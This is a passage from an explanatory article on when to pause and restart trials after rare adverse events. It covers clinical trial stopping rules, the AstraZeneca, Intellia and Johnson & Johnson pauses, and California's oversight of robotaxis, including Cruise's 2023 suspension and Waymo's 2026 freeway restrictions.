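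A Brazilian trial of mechanical clot removal after a stroke used this approach, as Ciolino and colleagues describe. The first interim analysis took place when 174 of the planned 690 patients had completed 90 days of follow-up. The p-value was 0.004, below the threshold of 0.0125, and the investigators stopped enrolling patients. By then 221 had joined, and the final analysis of all of them gave almost the same estimate of benefit as the first.

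Trials that stop early tend to overestimate treatment effects, because a lucky run of results makes stopping more likely. In another simulation in *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, the true effect was 0.35 standard deviations, but trials that found a significant benefit estimated the effect at 0.53 on average.

### Bayesian monitoring of toxicity

The boundaries above limit how often a team would be wrong over many repetitions of the trial. In Bayesian monitoring, the team calculates the probability that the drug is too toxic, given the reactions so far. Before the trial, it chooses a prior, which describes how likely it thinks each possible reaction rate is, and it updates the prior as it treats patients.

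Suppose a team will pause if there is more than an 80% probability that the true reaction rate exceeds 30%. A common prior is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and an average of a/(a + b). After x reactions in n patients, the parameters become a + x and b + n − x. A flat prior, with a = 1 and b = 1, makes every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. An optimistic prior, with a = 1 and b = 9, has an average of 10%.

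| Reactions so far | Probability that the rate exceeds 30%, flat prior | Same probability, optimistic prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 24% | 1% |
| 1 of 3 | 65% | 9% |
| 2 of 3 | 92% | 25% |
| 3 of 6 | 87% | 30% |

With the flat prior, the team pauses after two reactions in three patients, but with the optimistic prior it continues even after three in six. If the very first patient reacts, the flat prior gives 91%, so the team pauses immediately, while the optimistic prior gives 15%. After one event, the decision depends mostly on what the team believed beforehand. A team should therefore fix its prior before the trial and simulate how often the rule would stop a safe drug or miss a dangerous one. The FDA's January 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian methods sets out detailed expectations for such simulations, according to Mukherjee.

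### Less proof for harm than for benefit

Teams can set stopping boundaries for harm as well as benefit, but they rarely make them equally strict. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) advises that stopping early for harm should usually require less proof than stopping early for benefit. Wrongly stopping for benefit may put a useless treatment into general use, while wrongly stopping for harm may delay or lose a good drug but usually returns participants to standard care. Waiting for firmer proof of harm also exposes more participants to it.

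There is an exception when the drug also seems to have a benefit, such as preventing deaths. The FDA accepts that it may then be better to continue the trial and measure the harm more precisely, because patients and doctors will need to weigh the harm against the benefit.

### Data monitoring committees

In many large trials, a data monitoring committee does this weighing. Its members are clinicians and at least one statistician, all independent of the company, and they are often the only people who can see results by treatment while the trial is running. The FDA wants members to have no continuing financial relationship with the company apart from their committee fees, and to agree on a written charter before the first analysis. The company makes the final decision, but the committee can recommend continuing the trial, stopping it, or changing it, for example by excluding higher-risk patients,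 lowering the dose, or telling participants about a new risk and asking for their consent again.

Committees treat statistical boundaries as guides. CONSORT 2025, the current standard for reporting randomised trials, uses the term "stopping guidelines", according to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*. A boundary usually covers one outcome, while a committee also has to consider side effects, data quality and news from other trials. Ciolino and colleagues give the example of atabecestat, a drug for people with early Alzheimer's disease who did not yet have symptoms. The trial had no formal boundary for benefit. It ended after 557 of a planned 1,650 people had joined, because some had serious rises in liver enzymes and the likely benefit did not justify the risk. Researchers followed the participants for six months after they stopped treatment, and the final results also showed that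 the drug had made their thinking worse.

Committees can have this flexibility, even though stop rules need to be fixed in advance, because their members gain nothing from the drug's success and the company does not see the comparison they are judging. An operator that runs its own AI trial has neither protection. A safer rule would let the operator stop before the threshold but never continue past it.

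Early trials are often too short for such a committee. Kosov, Kloss and Bradley (2026), in *Beyond the IDMC*, describe the usual substitute, a safety review committee of the company's staff and the trial's doctors, ideally with one or two outsiders. It meets after each group of patients, and may hold an extra meeting if someone has a dose-limiting reaction before the group is complete. The paper recommends a review within 72 hours of the data becoming available. That would have been too slow in Rennes, unless the protocol had also suspended dosing until the committee met.

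### One event that nobody can explain

Group comparisons are almost useless after a single event. If a trial has two equal groups and the drug does nothing, one unexpected death still has a 50% chance of falling in the treated group. If n deaths all occur in the treated group, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)^n. Crossing Pocock's boundary for five looks takes seven such deaths, crossing Haybittle-Peto's before the final look takes eleven, and crossing O'Brien-Fleming's at the first look takes nineteen. Even a loose one-sided boundary for harm, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, takes five.

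The 3+3 design covers a first reaction, but it was built for side effects that are fairly common and that doctors know how to recognise. If the next three patients have no such reaction, the dose can be raised, whether or not anyone knows why the earlier patient reacted. For rare failures, a second group of the same size is a weak test. Suppose the hospital from the first section copied the rule and expanded after one more month of 10,000 orders without an overdose. If the true overdose rate were 100 per million orders, the system would still pass that test 37% of the time.

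Drug companies therefore also assess individual cases. According to the FDA, a single case of agranulocytosis (a collapse in the number of one type of white blood cell) or Stevens-Johnson syndrome (in which the skin blisters and peels), for example, may be enough to identify the drug as the cause. Both are rare in people who have not taken a drug. A heart attack in an older patient is much harder to interpret because some older patients would have heart attacks anyway, so the company has to compare rates between groups. US reporting rules similarly can require a company to report a single case to the FDA if the event is uncommon and has a known strong association with drugs, according to WCG, a clinical trial services company.

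The hospital's log shows that the AI system drafted the order, but neither the log nor a comparison with human doctors' error rates would explain why the system made the error.

In *Safety Considerations in Phase 1 Trials*, a talk for doctors who run trials, Toerner (2018) described the FDA's approach to a severe event in a first trial in humans. The event should halt dosing, enrolment or both, as the protocol specifies. The team follows the affected person until the event has resolved and reviews the safety data of everyone treated earlier. The trial can then resume, with or without changes to the protocol. The team keeps the FDA informed at every step, and the agency may impose a clinical hold, an order not to start or continue the trial. No step requires a p-value or a set number of healthy patients, so reviewers must judge how much evidence is enough to resume.

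## Trials paused for one patient: AstraZeneca in 2020 and Intellia in 2025

Reviewers faced this judgement in September 2020, after a woman who had received the Oxford-AstraZeneca Covid-19 vaccine in the British trial developed severe neurological symptoms. On 6 September AstraZeneca and the University of Oxford stopped vaccinating volunteers in every country where they were testing the vaccine. Medical Xpress (2020) quoted a company spokesman as saying that her symptoms were consistent with transverse myelitis, a rare inflammation of the spinal cord, but that nobody yet knew whether she had it.

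The trial had also paused for several days in July, after another vaccinated volunteer developed neurological symptoms. Reviewers judged that volunteer's previously undiagnosed multiple sclerosis unrelated to the vaccine, but they found no such explanation for the September case.

The trial's standard review process triggered the September pause, according to Oxford's statement in BBC Science Focus' *Oxford coronavirus vaccine*. An independent safety committee and the national regulators then reviewed the case, while volunteers kept their follow-up appointments. KFF Health News' *AstraZeneca Vaccine Trial Resumes In UK After Weeklong Pause* reports that AstraZeneca's chief executive, Pascal Soriot, told a group of investors that the symptoms were consistent with transverse myelitis. The company denied that the diagnosis was confirmed, and Oxford withheld medical details to protect the woman's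 privacy.

### Coincidence or cause

Transverse myelitis affects perhaps five people per million each year. Oxford said that about 18,000 people had received a study vaccine by then. If half of them had the Covid vaccine and doctors had followed them for three months on average, their total exposure was 2,250 person-years. Coincidence alone would then produce about 0.011 cases on average, so the chance of seeing even one was roughly 1%.

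Reviewers would have paused the trial for many other illnesses too. If fifty conditions, each equally rare, would have led to a pause, the chance that at least one of them appeared by coincidence was 1 − e^(−50 × 0.01125), or about 43%. These are rough assumptions, and the truth probably lies between 43% and the roughly 1% chance for transverse myelitis alone. Doctors had occasionally reported transverse myelitis after other vaccines, which made it more suspicious than an illness picked at random from the fifty.

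### Six days in Britain, 47 in the United States

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, said on 12 September that the trial could safely resume, as the independent committee had recommended. Neither body had established the cause. In a revised information sheet, Oxford told volunteers that reviewers thought the illnesses in the trial were either unlikely to be linked to the vaccine or impossible to attribute on the available evidence. AstraZeneca also promised to inform every investigator and participant and to disclose the incident on clinical registries, according to FDAnews' *AstraZeneca Resumes Phase 3 COVID-19 Vaccine Trial in UK*. Disclosure gave the volunteers an informed choice that Biotrial had not given its volunteers in Rennes, but it did not reduce the risk from the vaccine itself.

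According to BioPharma-Reporter's *AstraZeneca resumes US COVID 19 vaccine trial* (2020), trials in Brazil, South Africa and Japan restarted within weeks. The FDA did not authorise the American restart until 23 October, 47 days after the pause began. AstraZeneca said in *FDA authorises restart of the COVID-19 AZD1222 vaccine US Phase III trial* that the agency had reviewed all the safety data from trials worldwide and concluded that it was safe to resume, which did not establish what had caused the illness.

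Several things may explain the gap between the two countries. The woman, her doctors and her records were in Britain, where the regulator could question the trial team directly. The FDA also seems to have looked at more evidence. Reuters reported that the agency had asked for data on earlier vaccines the same Oxford scientists had built with similar technology. Science News' *Here’s what pausing the AstraZeneca-Oxford coronavirus vaccine trial really means* reported that AstraZeneca had only just started recruiting Americans. A long review therefore left few American volunteers waiting for a second dose.

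The extra six weeks did not settle whether the vaccine had caused the woman's illness. When the researchers published results in The Lancet in December 2020, they still classed it as possibly related. In January 2022 the European Medicines Agency's safety committee recommended listing transverse myelitis as a very rare side effect because it had concluded that a causal link was at least a reasonable possibility. By then doctors had given many millions of doses. A review of a trial with 18,000 people probably could not have reached that conclusion in 2020.

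### How a clinical hold works

The FDA can keep a trial stopped with a clinical hold, under the rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010). A hold can cover one trial of a drug or all of them. The FDA may impose it on any of these grounds:

- The trial exposes people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury.
- The investigators are not qualified.
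- The brochure that tells investigators about the drug is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.
- The company has not supplied enough information to assess the risks.
- In the later phases of testing, the trial's design clearly cannot meet its objectives.

The FDA can stop a trial over missing information alone, so it does not have to show first that the drug caused an unexplained injury.

Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, the FDA must try to resolve the problem with the company before imposing a hold. According to FDA guidance, this discussion resolves most potential holds, particularly those over inadequate monitoring of patients. If it fails, the agency can impose the hold by telephone, but it must send a written explanation within 30 days. The company must then address every deficiency in that letter. Once the FDA has a complete response, it has 30 days to lift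 or maintain the hold, and must give its reasons. Only a division director, or someone acting as one, can make the decision. The regulation sets no deadline for the company's response, though the FDA may declare an application inactive after a year on hold.

A hold also changes what happens if the regulator does nothing. A company that applies to start testing a new drug may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. After a hold, which one serious event can trigger, the company has to wait for the agency's permission to proceed, however long that takes.

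### Intellia's liver reaction

In 2025, the American gene-editing company Intellia Therapeutics was running two late-stage trials of nexiguran ziclumeran, or nex-z, a drug for transthyretin amyloidosis. In this disease, a misfolded protein builds up in the heart, nerves and other organs. A single infusion permanently disables the gene for that protein in the patient's liver, so a pause can protect only people who have not yet had the infusion. Intellia estimated that about 450 people had already received it, according to AABB's *FDA Places Clinical Hold on Intellia’s Gene Therapy Trials Following Patient Hospitalization* (2025), a news item from a professional body for blood and cell therapies.

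In October a man in the larger trial, MAGNITUDE, went into hospital with a grade 4 (life-threatening) rise in liver enzymes, which leak into the blood from damaged liver cells. His bilirubin, a waste product that a healthy liver clears, had risen too. The reaction met the pausing criteria in the trial's protocol. Intellia announced on 27 October that it had paused both trials, and on 29 October the FDA placed both on clinical hold. Intellia had already stopped dosing under its own rule, so the hold mainly meant that it could not restart without the FDA's permission.

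Intellia had reported a similar grade 4 rise in another patient earlier in the year, which analysts at BMO Capital Markets called a "non-concern", according to BioSpace's *Intellia Pauses Phase III ATTR Trials for CRISPR Gene Therapy*.

The man died on 5 November. Intellia Therapeutics (2025) announced the death the next day and said that his doctor had described a case "with complicating comorbidities", meaning other illnesses. In January the company's chief executive, John Leonard, said that an investigation had found that the man, who was in his 80s, died of an infection, not the liver reaction, according to Clinical Trials Arena. In March, Fierce Biotech's *FDA fully releases clinical hold on Intellia CRISPR gene therapy trials* still described liver toxicity that later led to death. Leonard has an obvious interest in that finding, but the case for the pause does not depend on it, because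 the liver reaction had met the stop rule while the man was alive.

### Two trials, two restarts

The FDA lifted the hold on the smaller trial, MAGNITUDE-2, about five weeks before it lifted the hold on MAGNITUDE. The last row of this table is an estimate based on the trials' planned sizes and the share of patients who receive the drug.

| | MAGNITUDE | MAGNITUDE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect of the disease | Heart failure | Nerve damage |
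| Enrolled when the hold began | More than 650 | 47 |
| Share receiving nex-z | Two thirds | Half |
| Grade 4 liver enzyme rises | Under 1% of those enrolled | None |
| Company announced end of hold | 2 March 2026 | 27 January 2026 |
| Planned size at restart | About 1,200 | About 60 |
| Infusions of nex-z still to give | About 370 | 6 or 7 |

Intellia did not explain why the FDA treated the trials differently. The absence of grade 4 reactions in MAGNITUDE-2 is a weak reason, because only about 24 people in that trial had received nex-z. Intellia's figure of under 1% includes people on placebo, so the rate among those who received the drug could have been as high as 1.5%. At that rate, a group of 24 would have no grade 4 reactions about 70% of the time.

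A better reason for letting the smaller trial, MAGNITUDE-2, resume first is that it had far fewer infusions left, so it would expose very few people to a risk that nobody yet understood. At a rate of 1%, there would be three or four more grade 4 reactions in MAGNITUDE before it finished, and probably none in MAGNITUDE-2.

In March, Intellia Therapeutics (2026) listed three conditions for both trials: closer monitoring of liver tests, guidance on short-term steroid treatment if enzymes rose soon after the infusion, and the exclusion of patients with certain liver abnormalities. MAGNITUDE also had to exclude people with recent cardiovascular instability or an ejection fraction below 25%, meaning the heart pumps out less than a quarter of the blood in its main chamber with each beat. Fierce Biotech reported that analysts at the investment bank Evercore ISI called the changes "modest" and pointed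 out that the cause of the liver toxicity was still unknown.

Some of these conditions can work even if the cause is unknown. Frequent blood tests will detect liver damage early, whatever caused it. Steroids are less certain to help, since they work mainly if the immune system is involved. The exclusions depend on a guess about who is most at risk, or at least who is least likely to survive a bad reaction.

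In August 2026, after both trials had resumed, Intellia Therapeutics (2026) reported a genetic analysis of more than 600 patient samples. The highest enzyme rises had occurred in people who carried one variant of a human leukocyte antigen (HLA) gene, a type of gene that helps the immune system tell the body's own cells from foreign ones. This suggests an immune reaction, which makes the steroids seem more likely to help, but it does not yet establish the root cause. Intellia did not say how many carriers had taken the drug without trouble.

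If the link holds up, it could lead to a much more precise restriction than those in force at the restart. Doctors who prescribe abacavir, an HIV drug, test patients for a different HLA variant and don't give the drug to carriers, which has almost eliminated a dangerous allergic reaction. As of August, Intellia was giving test results to investigators and to patients enrolled or entering screening, and was discussing the finding with the FDA and other regulators. Both trials were enrolling patients, and the company expected MAGNITUDE-2 to finish enrolling before the end of 2026.

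### What the delays cost

The holds lasted about three months for MAGNITUDE-2 and four for MAGNITUDE, but enrolment did not resume in either trial until the second quarter of 2026, at least five months after the pause. The FDA's permission was not enough, because Intellia also had to deal with ethics committees, investigators and regulators in other countries. By law, the FDA could have taken at most 60 of the roughly 90 days of the MAGNITUDE-2 hold, unless it had rejected an earlier response from Intellia. Intellia presumably spent the rest preparing its response.

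Intellia's shares fell 15.6% in early trading on news of the hold, from $13.12 to $11.07, according to BioSpace's *Life-Threatening Liver Toxicity Triggers FDA Freeze on Two Intellia Gene Therapy Studies*. They were at $14.12 on the morning the company announced the end of the second hold. The harm to patients from the delay is harder to estimate because it depends on whether nex-z works. If it does, people with a progressive disease will wait at least five months longer for it, although other treatments exist.

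The delay to AstraZeneca's American trial seemed far more harmful at the time, during a pandemic with no vaccine available. With hindsight it probably did Americans little harm, because the FDA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines in December 2020 and never authorised AstraZeneca's. Even the effect on the trial's timetable is uncertain, because a vaccine trial ends when enough volunteers have caught the disease, and infections in the United States rose steeply that winter. But nobody reviewing the case in September could have relied on any of this. If the other two vaccines had failed, the six-week delay could have led to many deaths.

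### Johnson & Johnson's two pauses

On 13 April 2021, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine, which was already in general use. Among about 6.8 million people vaccinated, six women had developed clots in the veins that drain the brain, together with a low count of platelets, the blood cells that form clots. The agencies acted on so few cases because the combination is very unusual and because the same disorder had appeared in Europe after AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses similar technology. They also wanted to warn doctors quickly, since heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could make this kind worse.

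During the ten-day pause, the count rose to 15 cases in about 8 million doses. By March 2022 the FDA had confirmed 60 cases, or 3.2 per million doses.

| Date | Confirmed cases | Rate per million doses |
|---|---|---|
| 13 April 2021 | 6 | 0.9 |
| 23 April 2021 | 15 | 1.9 |
| March 2022 | 60 | 3.2 |

The exact 95% interval for the first count runs from 0.3 to 1.9 per million, and the rate that the FDA eventually reported was well outside it. The interval was calculated correctly, but the count was incomplete because some recently vaccinated people had not yet fallen ill, and doctors who did not know about the disorder had no reason to report it. The pause helped to produce a better count.

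The agencies concluded that the vaccine's benefits outweighed the risk, which was highest in women under 50, and restarted vaccinations with a warning about it. In May 2022 the FDA limited the vaccine to adults who could not or would not take a different one.

Many people feared that such pauses would put the public off vaccines altogether. Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, recall the same warnings from March 2021, when several European countries suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine. *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)* describes two large online surveys of adults about the American pause of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Two thirds of respondents knew about the pause, and 44% of those could name blood clots as the reason without a prompt. People who said the pause had made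 them less willing to be vaccinated were less inclined towards every vaccine, not just Johnson & Johnson's. The share of unvaccinated people who were hesitant rose before and during the pause, then levelled off. The researchers concluded that the pause was unlikely to be a major barrier to uptake.

This is reassuring but not strong evidence. The surveys measured what people said about vaccines and had no comparison group that lived through the same weeks without a pause. The trend among unvaccinated people is also hard to interpret, because willing people leave that group as soon as they get a dose, so hesitancy in the group can rise even if nobody changes their mind. The surveys did find a possible weakness in the restart. Of the 30 respondents who got the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after the pause, about a fifth said nobody had told them about the clotting risk.

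Johnson & Johnson's vaccine had already been paused once before April. In October 2020 the company stopped its main trial for eleven days because one vaccinated volunteer, a 25-year-old man, had a clot in the veins that drain the brain. It resumed the trial after finding no clear cause and no evidence that the vaccine was responsible. The trial finished with about 22,000 people vaccinated, and the FDA authorised the vaccine in February 2021. The man's illness fitted the same pattern as the April cases, but this became clear only after those cases.

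Vaccinating more trial volunteers would probably not have revealed the clotting risk. At 3.2 cases per million, there was a 93% chance that another 22,000 vaccinated volunteers would have produced no second case. Expanding to millions of people exposed the problem, and a standing instruction to look for that particular kind of clot from the first day might have helped.

Of these pauses, only AstraZeneca's in July 2020 was clearly a false alarm. Nobody knows whether the vaccine caused the woman's illness that September, though the later decision in Europe makes a link more plausible than it seemed then. Johnson & Johnson's April pause responded to a real harm, and Intellia's almost certainly did too. The October 2020 pause was not a false alarm, though it looked like one for six months. An operator that judges its pauses soon after each restart will probably count too many as false alarms.

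## California's disengagement reports and the rules that replaced them

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars. From 2014 it required companies to report how often people had to take over from a car during tests. No count ever triggered a pause, and in April 2026 the DMV dropped the requirement.

### What companies reported

*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, then section 227.50 of the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. In a car without a driver, the term covered any case where someone's safety required switching the system off.

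Each company with a testing permit sent the DMV a report by 1 January each year, covering the twelve months to the end of November. For every disengagement, the report gave the type of road, whether a driver was on board, who or what had initiated the disengagement, and a plain-language account of the cause. It also listed how many miles each car had driven in autonomous mode each month. The DMV might not hear about a disengagement on 1 December until thirteen months later.

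The last disengagement reports covered more than 9 million test miles driven between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). They left out cars operating under a deployment permit, which a company needs to run a commercial service.

Section 227.50 set no limit on disengagements, so a company could report any number of them and carry on testing. The DMV could suspend a permit if it thought the cars posed an unreasonable risk, but it made that judgement case by case.

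### Why the count misled

Journalists ranked companies by miles per disengagement, although the DMV warned that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The figures were hard to compare partly because each company decided for itself when safety had required a takeover. Apple at first reported every takeover, which gave it more than one disengagement per mile. In July 2018 it began to report only those it considered important, and its rate fell to about one per 2,000 miles. In 2026 the DMV itself described the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine ones, but the text of section 227.50 was narrower.

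Companies also tested on different routes. A car meets far fewer cyclists and double-parked vans on an empty highway than in central San Francisco, so a company could improve its disengagement rate by choosing easier roads.

The most damaging problem was the effect on test drivers. In a hypothetical example, two companies test identical cars over the same distance, but one company's drivers take over whenever they feel uneasy, while the other's wait until they are sure they need to.

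| | Cautious drivers | Reluctant drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Test miles | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Dangerous errors by the car | 5 | 5 |
| Errors the driver caught | 5 | 4 |
| Precautionary takeovers | 45 | 0 |
| Reported disengagements | 50 | 4 |
| Miles per disengagement | 2,000 | 25,000 |

The second company looks more than twelve times better, even though only its drivers missed a dangerous error. A precautionary takeover is a false alarm that adds only a few seconds of manual driving. The reports counted it the same as a real failure and left out failures that the driver missed.

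In the year to November 2022, Cruise, the robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, reported about one disengagement per 96,000 test miles, compared with about one per 17,000 for its rival Waymo. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023.

### Cruise in October 2023

Cruise had already received one warning. In August 2023, one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and the company agreed to halve its driverless fleet in San Francisco at the DMV's request while the DMV investigated.

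On the evening of 2 October, a human driver in the city hit a woman who was crossing the street, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and its programmed response was to pull out of traffic. The car moved off again, dragging the woman underneath it for about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

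Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV's suspension order, Cruise showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and did not mention the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video at the meeting. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had probably tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection. But senior people at Cruise already knew about the dragging, and nobody from Cruise told the DMV about it at the meeting.

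On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, though Cruise could still test with a safety driver. The DMV's main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Misrepresentation was already a ground for suspension, and it remains one in the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the 2026 rules. The DMV can suspend a permit on this ground immediately, without the 30 days' notice that many other grounds require.

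Withheld evidence should be treated this severely because a regulator learns about most of a company's driving from the company itself. If the company leaves out the worst few seconds of one crash, the regulator has to give less weight to everything else the company reports, including its miles without a crash.

The collision alone was weak evidence of how often such collisions would happen. Cruise's driverless cars had covered about 5 million miles, and one collision in that distance is compatible with a rate anywhere from one per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million. Cruise estimated that, without a software change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If so, the chance of seeing at least one in the first 5 million miles was between 5% and 39%.

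Cruise stopped driverless operation across the country on 26 October. In early November it recalled 950 cars to change the software so that they would stay still after a similar collision. Cruise had found and fixed a technical cause within about five weeks of the collision, but this did not restore the DMV's confidence.

Cruise tried to restart in stages. In spring 2024 it returned to Phoenix with human drivers, then let the automated system drive under supervision. It did the same in Texas, and that autumn it returned to the San Francisco Bay Area with a few human-driven cars. In December 2024, before Cruise had resumed driverless rides anywhere, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. General Motors cited the cost and the competition, so the suspension was probably not the only reason, but Cruise lost more than a year to it while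 Waymo kept expanding.

US road safety regulators separately fined Cruise $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports. In November 2024, the company admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

Another robotaxi company, Pony.ai, had an easier restart after a single crash in 2021. A software error shut down its automated system, and the car hit barriers in the road. Federal regulators accepted that Pony.ai had corrected the code immediately. The company had explained the fault, but it still restarted with more supervision than before. According to a California State Assembly paper, the DMV reinstated its permit by late 2022 but required a safety driver.

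### What companies report now

The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the agency dropped the old count because disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights", as test drivers often took over for routine or cautious reasons. The companies had argued the same and collectively opposed any expansion of the reports. They had an interest in a narrower measure, but they were right that the old one discouraged caution.

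The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out three replacements:

- **System failures.** A company must report every malfunction that keeps the automated system from driving reliably and makes a test driver take over. It cannot leave one out because a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened.
- **Immobilisations.** When a driverless car gets stuck in the road and people have to intervene, the company reports how long it stood there, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks.
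- **Hard braking.** The company reports any braking that cuts speed by at least 3 metres per second, with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more.

Hard braking is the least open to interpretation, because a computer can detect it without anyone deciding whether it mattered. Reports of hard braking still include some good driving, such as stopping for a child, and they exclude braking on the many city streets with lower speed limits.

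System failures are harder to classify. A car can misjudge a cyclist while its sensors and computers all work normally, and the company has to decide whether this was a malfunction. The DMV has also given up some useful information, because companies no longer have to report a test driver's unease, which may be the first sign of a fault that nobody can yet name.

Counting immobilisations could discourage a different kind of caution, because a company under pressure to reduce them might program its cars to move when they should wait. The DMV has good reason to count them, since a stuck car annoys other drivers and may delay an ambulance. But the woman in San Francisco would have been safer if the Cruise car had stayed where it was and blocked the lane.

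These requirements are now in force. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the rules on 28 April, and some provisions applied immediately. The emergency-response provisions applied from 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. The new reports became mandatory 120 days after the rules took effect, which is 26 August if counted from the announcement. Companies file them monthly, so the DMV should learn of a system failure within about six weeks.

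The rules may not last in their present form. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, reported in May that the California Teamsters union had promised to sue and that leading politicians wanted to overturn the rules.

### Permits in stages

A company has to test with a safety driver first, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each testing stage requires at least 50,000 miles for most light vehicles and 500,000 miles for heavy trucks.

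The company must also describe its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The description must cover how the company investigates incidents and how it shares information with the DMV, which is where Cruise failed. The DMV may ask outside experts to review the description, but the company does not have to hand over all the supporting evidence. An earlier draft would have required an updated safety case within ten business days of any material change. The DMV removed that requirement after companies objected that it was unclear and burdensome.

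A company must apply again before it adds a new area, type of road or vehicle model, changes its operating hours, lifts a restriction such as one on bad weather, raises the top speed by more than 15 mph, or changes the level of automation. As evidence, it has to drive at least 25,000 test miles in the conditions it wants to add. If it wants to widen driverless testing, it must drive those miles with a safety driver, so the expansion begins one stage back. This is a sensible model for other AI trials, but the list leaves out two important changes, a bigger fleet and a new software version. Under these provisions, a company could run ten times as many cars on the same streets without new evidence.

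### How many miles are enough

Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm's analysis, says that California is the only state to require a fixed number of test miles. The requirement helps catch frequent faults. If a car makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles on average, it has a 99% chance of making at least one in 50,000 miles.

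It is far too small to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND, calculates how many miles that would take. American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years.

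Injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so measuring their rate takes less driving. Proving an improvement takes much more driving than ruling out a worse record. The second row of this table assumes that the fleet is 20% safer and accepts a one in five chance of failing to show it.

| What the fleet must show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
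|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, after a record with no such event | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

A fleet that drives 50,000 miles without an injury could still have a true rate of up to 60 injuries per million miles, 78 times the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove safety before launch through test driving alone and would need other methods.

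Fleets have since covered some of the distances that seemed out of reach in 2016. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June, and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. This mileage is well past the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated for injuries.

It is also close to their 275 million miles for deaths, but that figure applies only to a record with no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and killed someone. Waymo did not cause the crash, but if the death counts, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same, but Waymo has changed its software many times. Most of these miles came after commercial launch, so they could not have informed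 the decision to launch.

### Restricting a fleet instead of suspending it

In August 2023 the DMV had to ask Cruise to halve its fleet. Now it can order a company to use fewer cars, avoid certain places or types of road, drive more slowly, stay off the road in bad weather, operate for fewer hours, or put a safety driver back in the car. This makes it easier to respond proportionately to a single event. A regulator that can only suspend a permit may hesitate after an ambiguous crash, because a suspension would shut down the whole service even if the crash turned out to be a false alarm.

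The DMV can restrict or suspend a permit immediately if there is an "imminent hazard", which the rules define as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operation continues unrestricted before an investigation is complete. The DMV can therefore act on an anomaly before it knows the cause. In less urgent cases, it usually has to give notice before suspending a permit, 15 days for testing and 30 for deployment. It must often show an "unreasonable risk", which Covington points out the rules do not define. The rules still do not set a number of failures, stuck cars or collisions at which the DMV must act.

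The rules are equally open-ended about what a company must do to restart. It must describe how it has addressed "the deficiencies" that led to the restriction, and the DMV must lift the restriction once satisfied. This works well for a fault like Pony.ai's, which engineers had found and corrected. After an unexplained event, the company can describe only its precautions, and the DMV has to decide whether they are enough. The rules don't require a minimum number of incident-free miles or an independent review before a restart.

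In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's cars from California's freeways, citing an imminent hazard, but let them keep running on city streets (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

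## Waymo on freeways in 2026: three restrictions and two restarts

California's order was the third restriction on Waymo's freeway driving in 2026. Waymo had imposed the other two itself, in April and May, and its own committee had set the conditions for lifting them. After each restart, its cars drove into closed lanes again.

Most of the chronology up to July comes from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Waymo owns all the cars involved, so the recall was a software update to its own fleet.

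### April: closure signs in Phoenix

On 11 April a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a construction zone. On 19 April five more did the same. In all six cases the closure had been planned, and the cars failed to recognise the signs.

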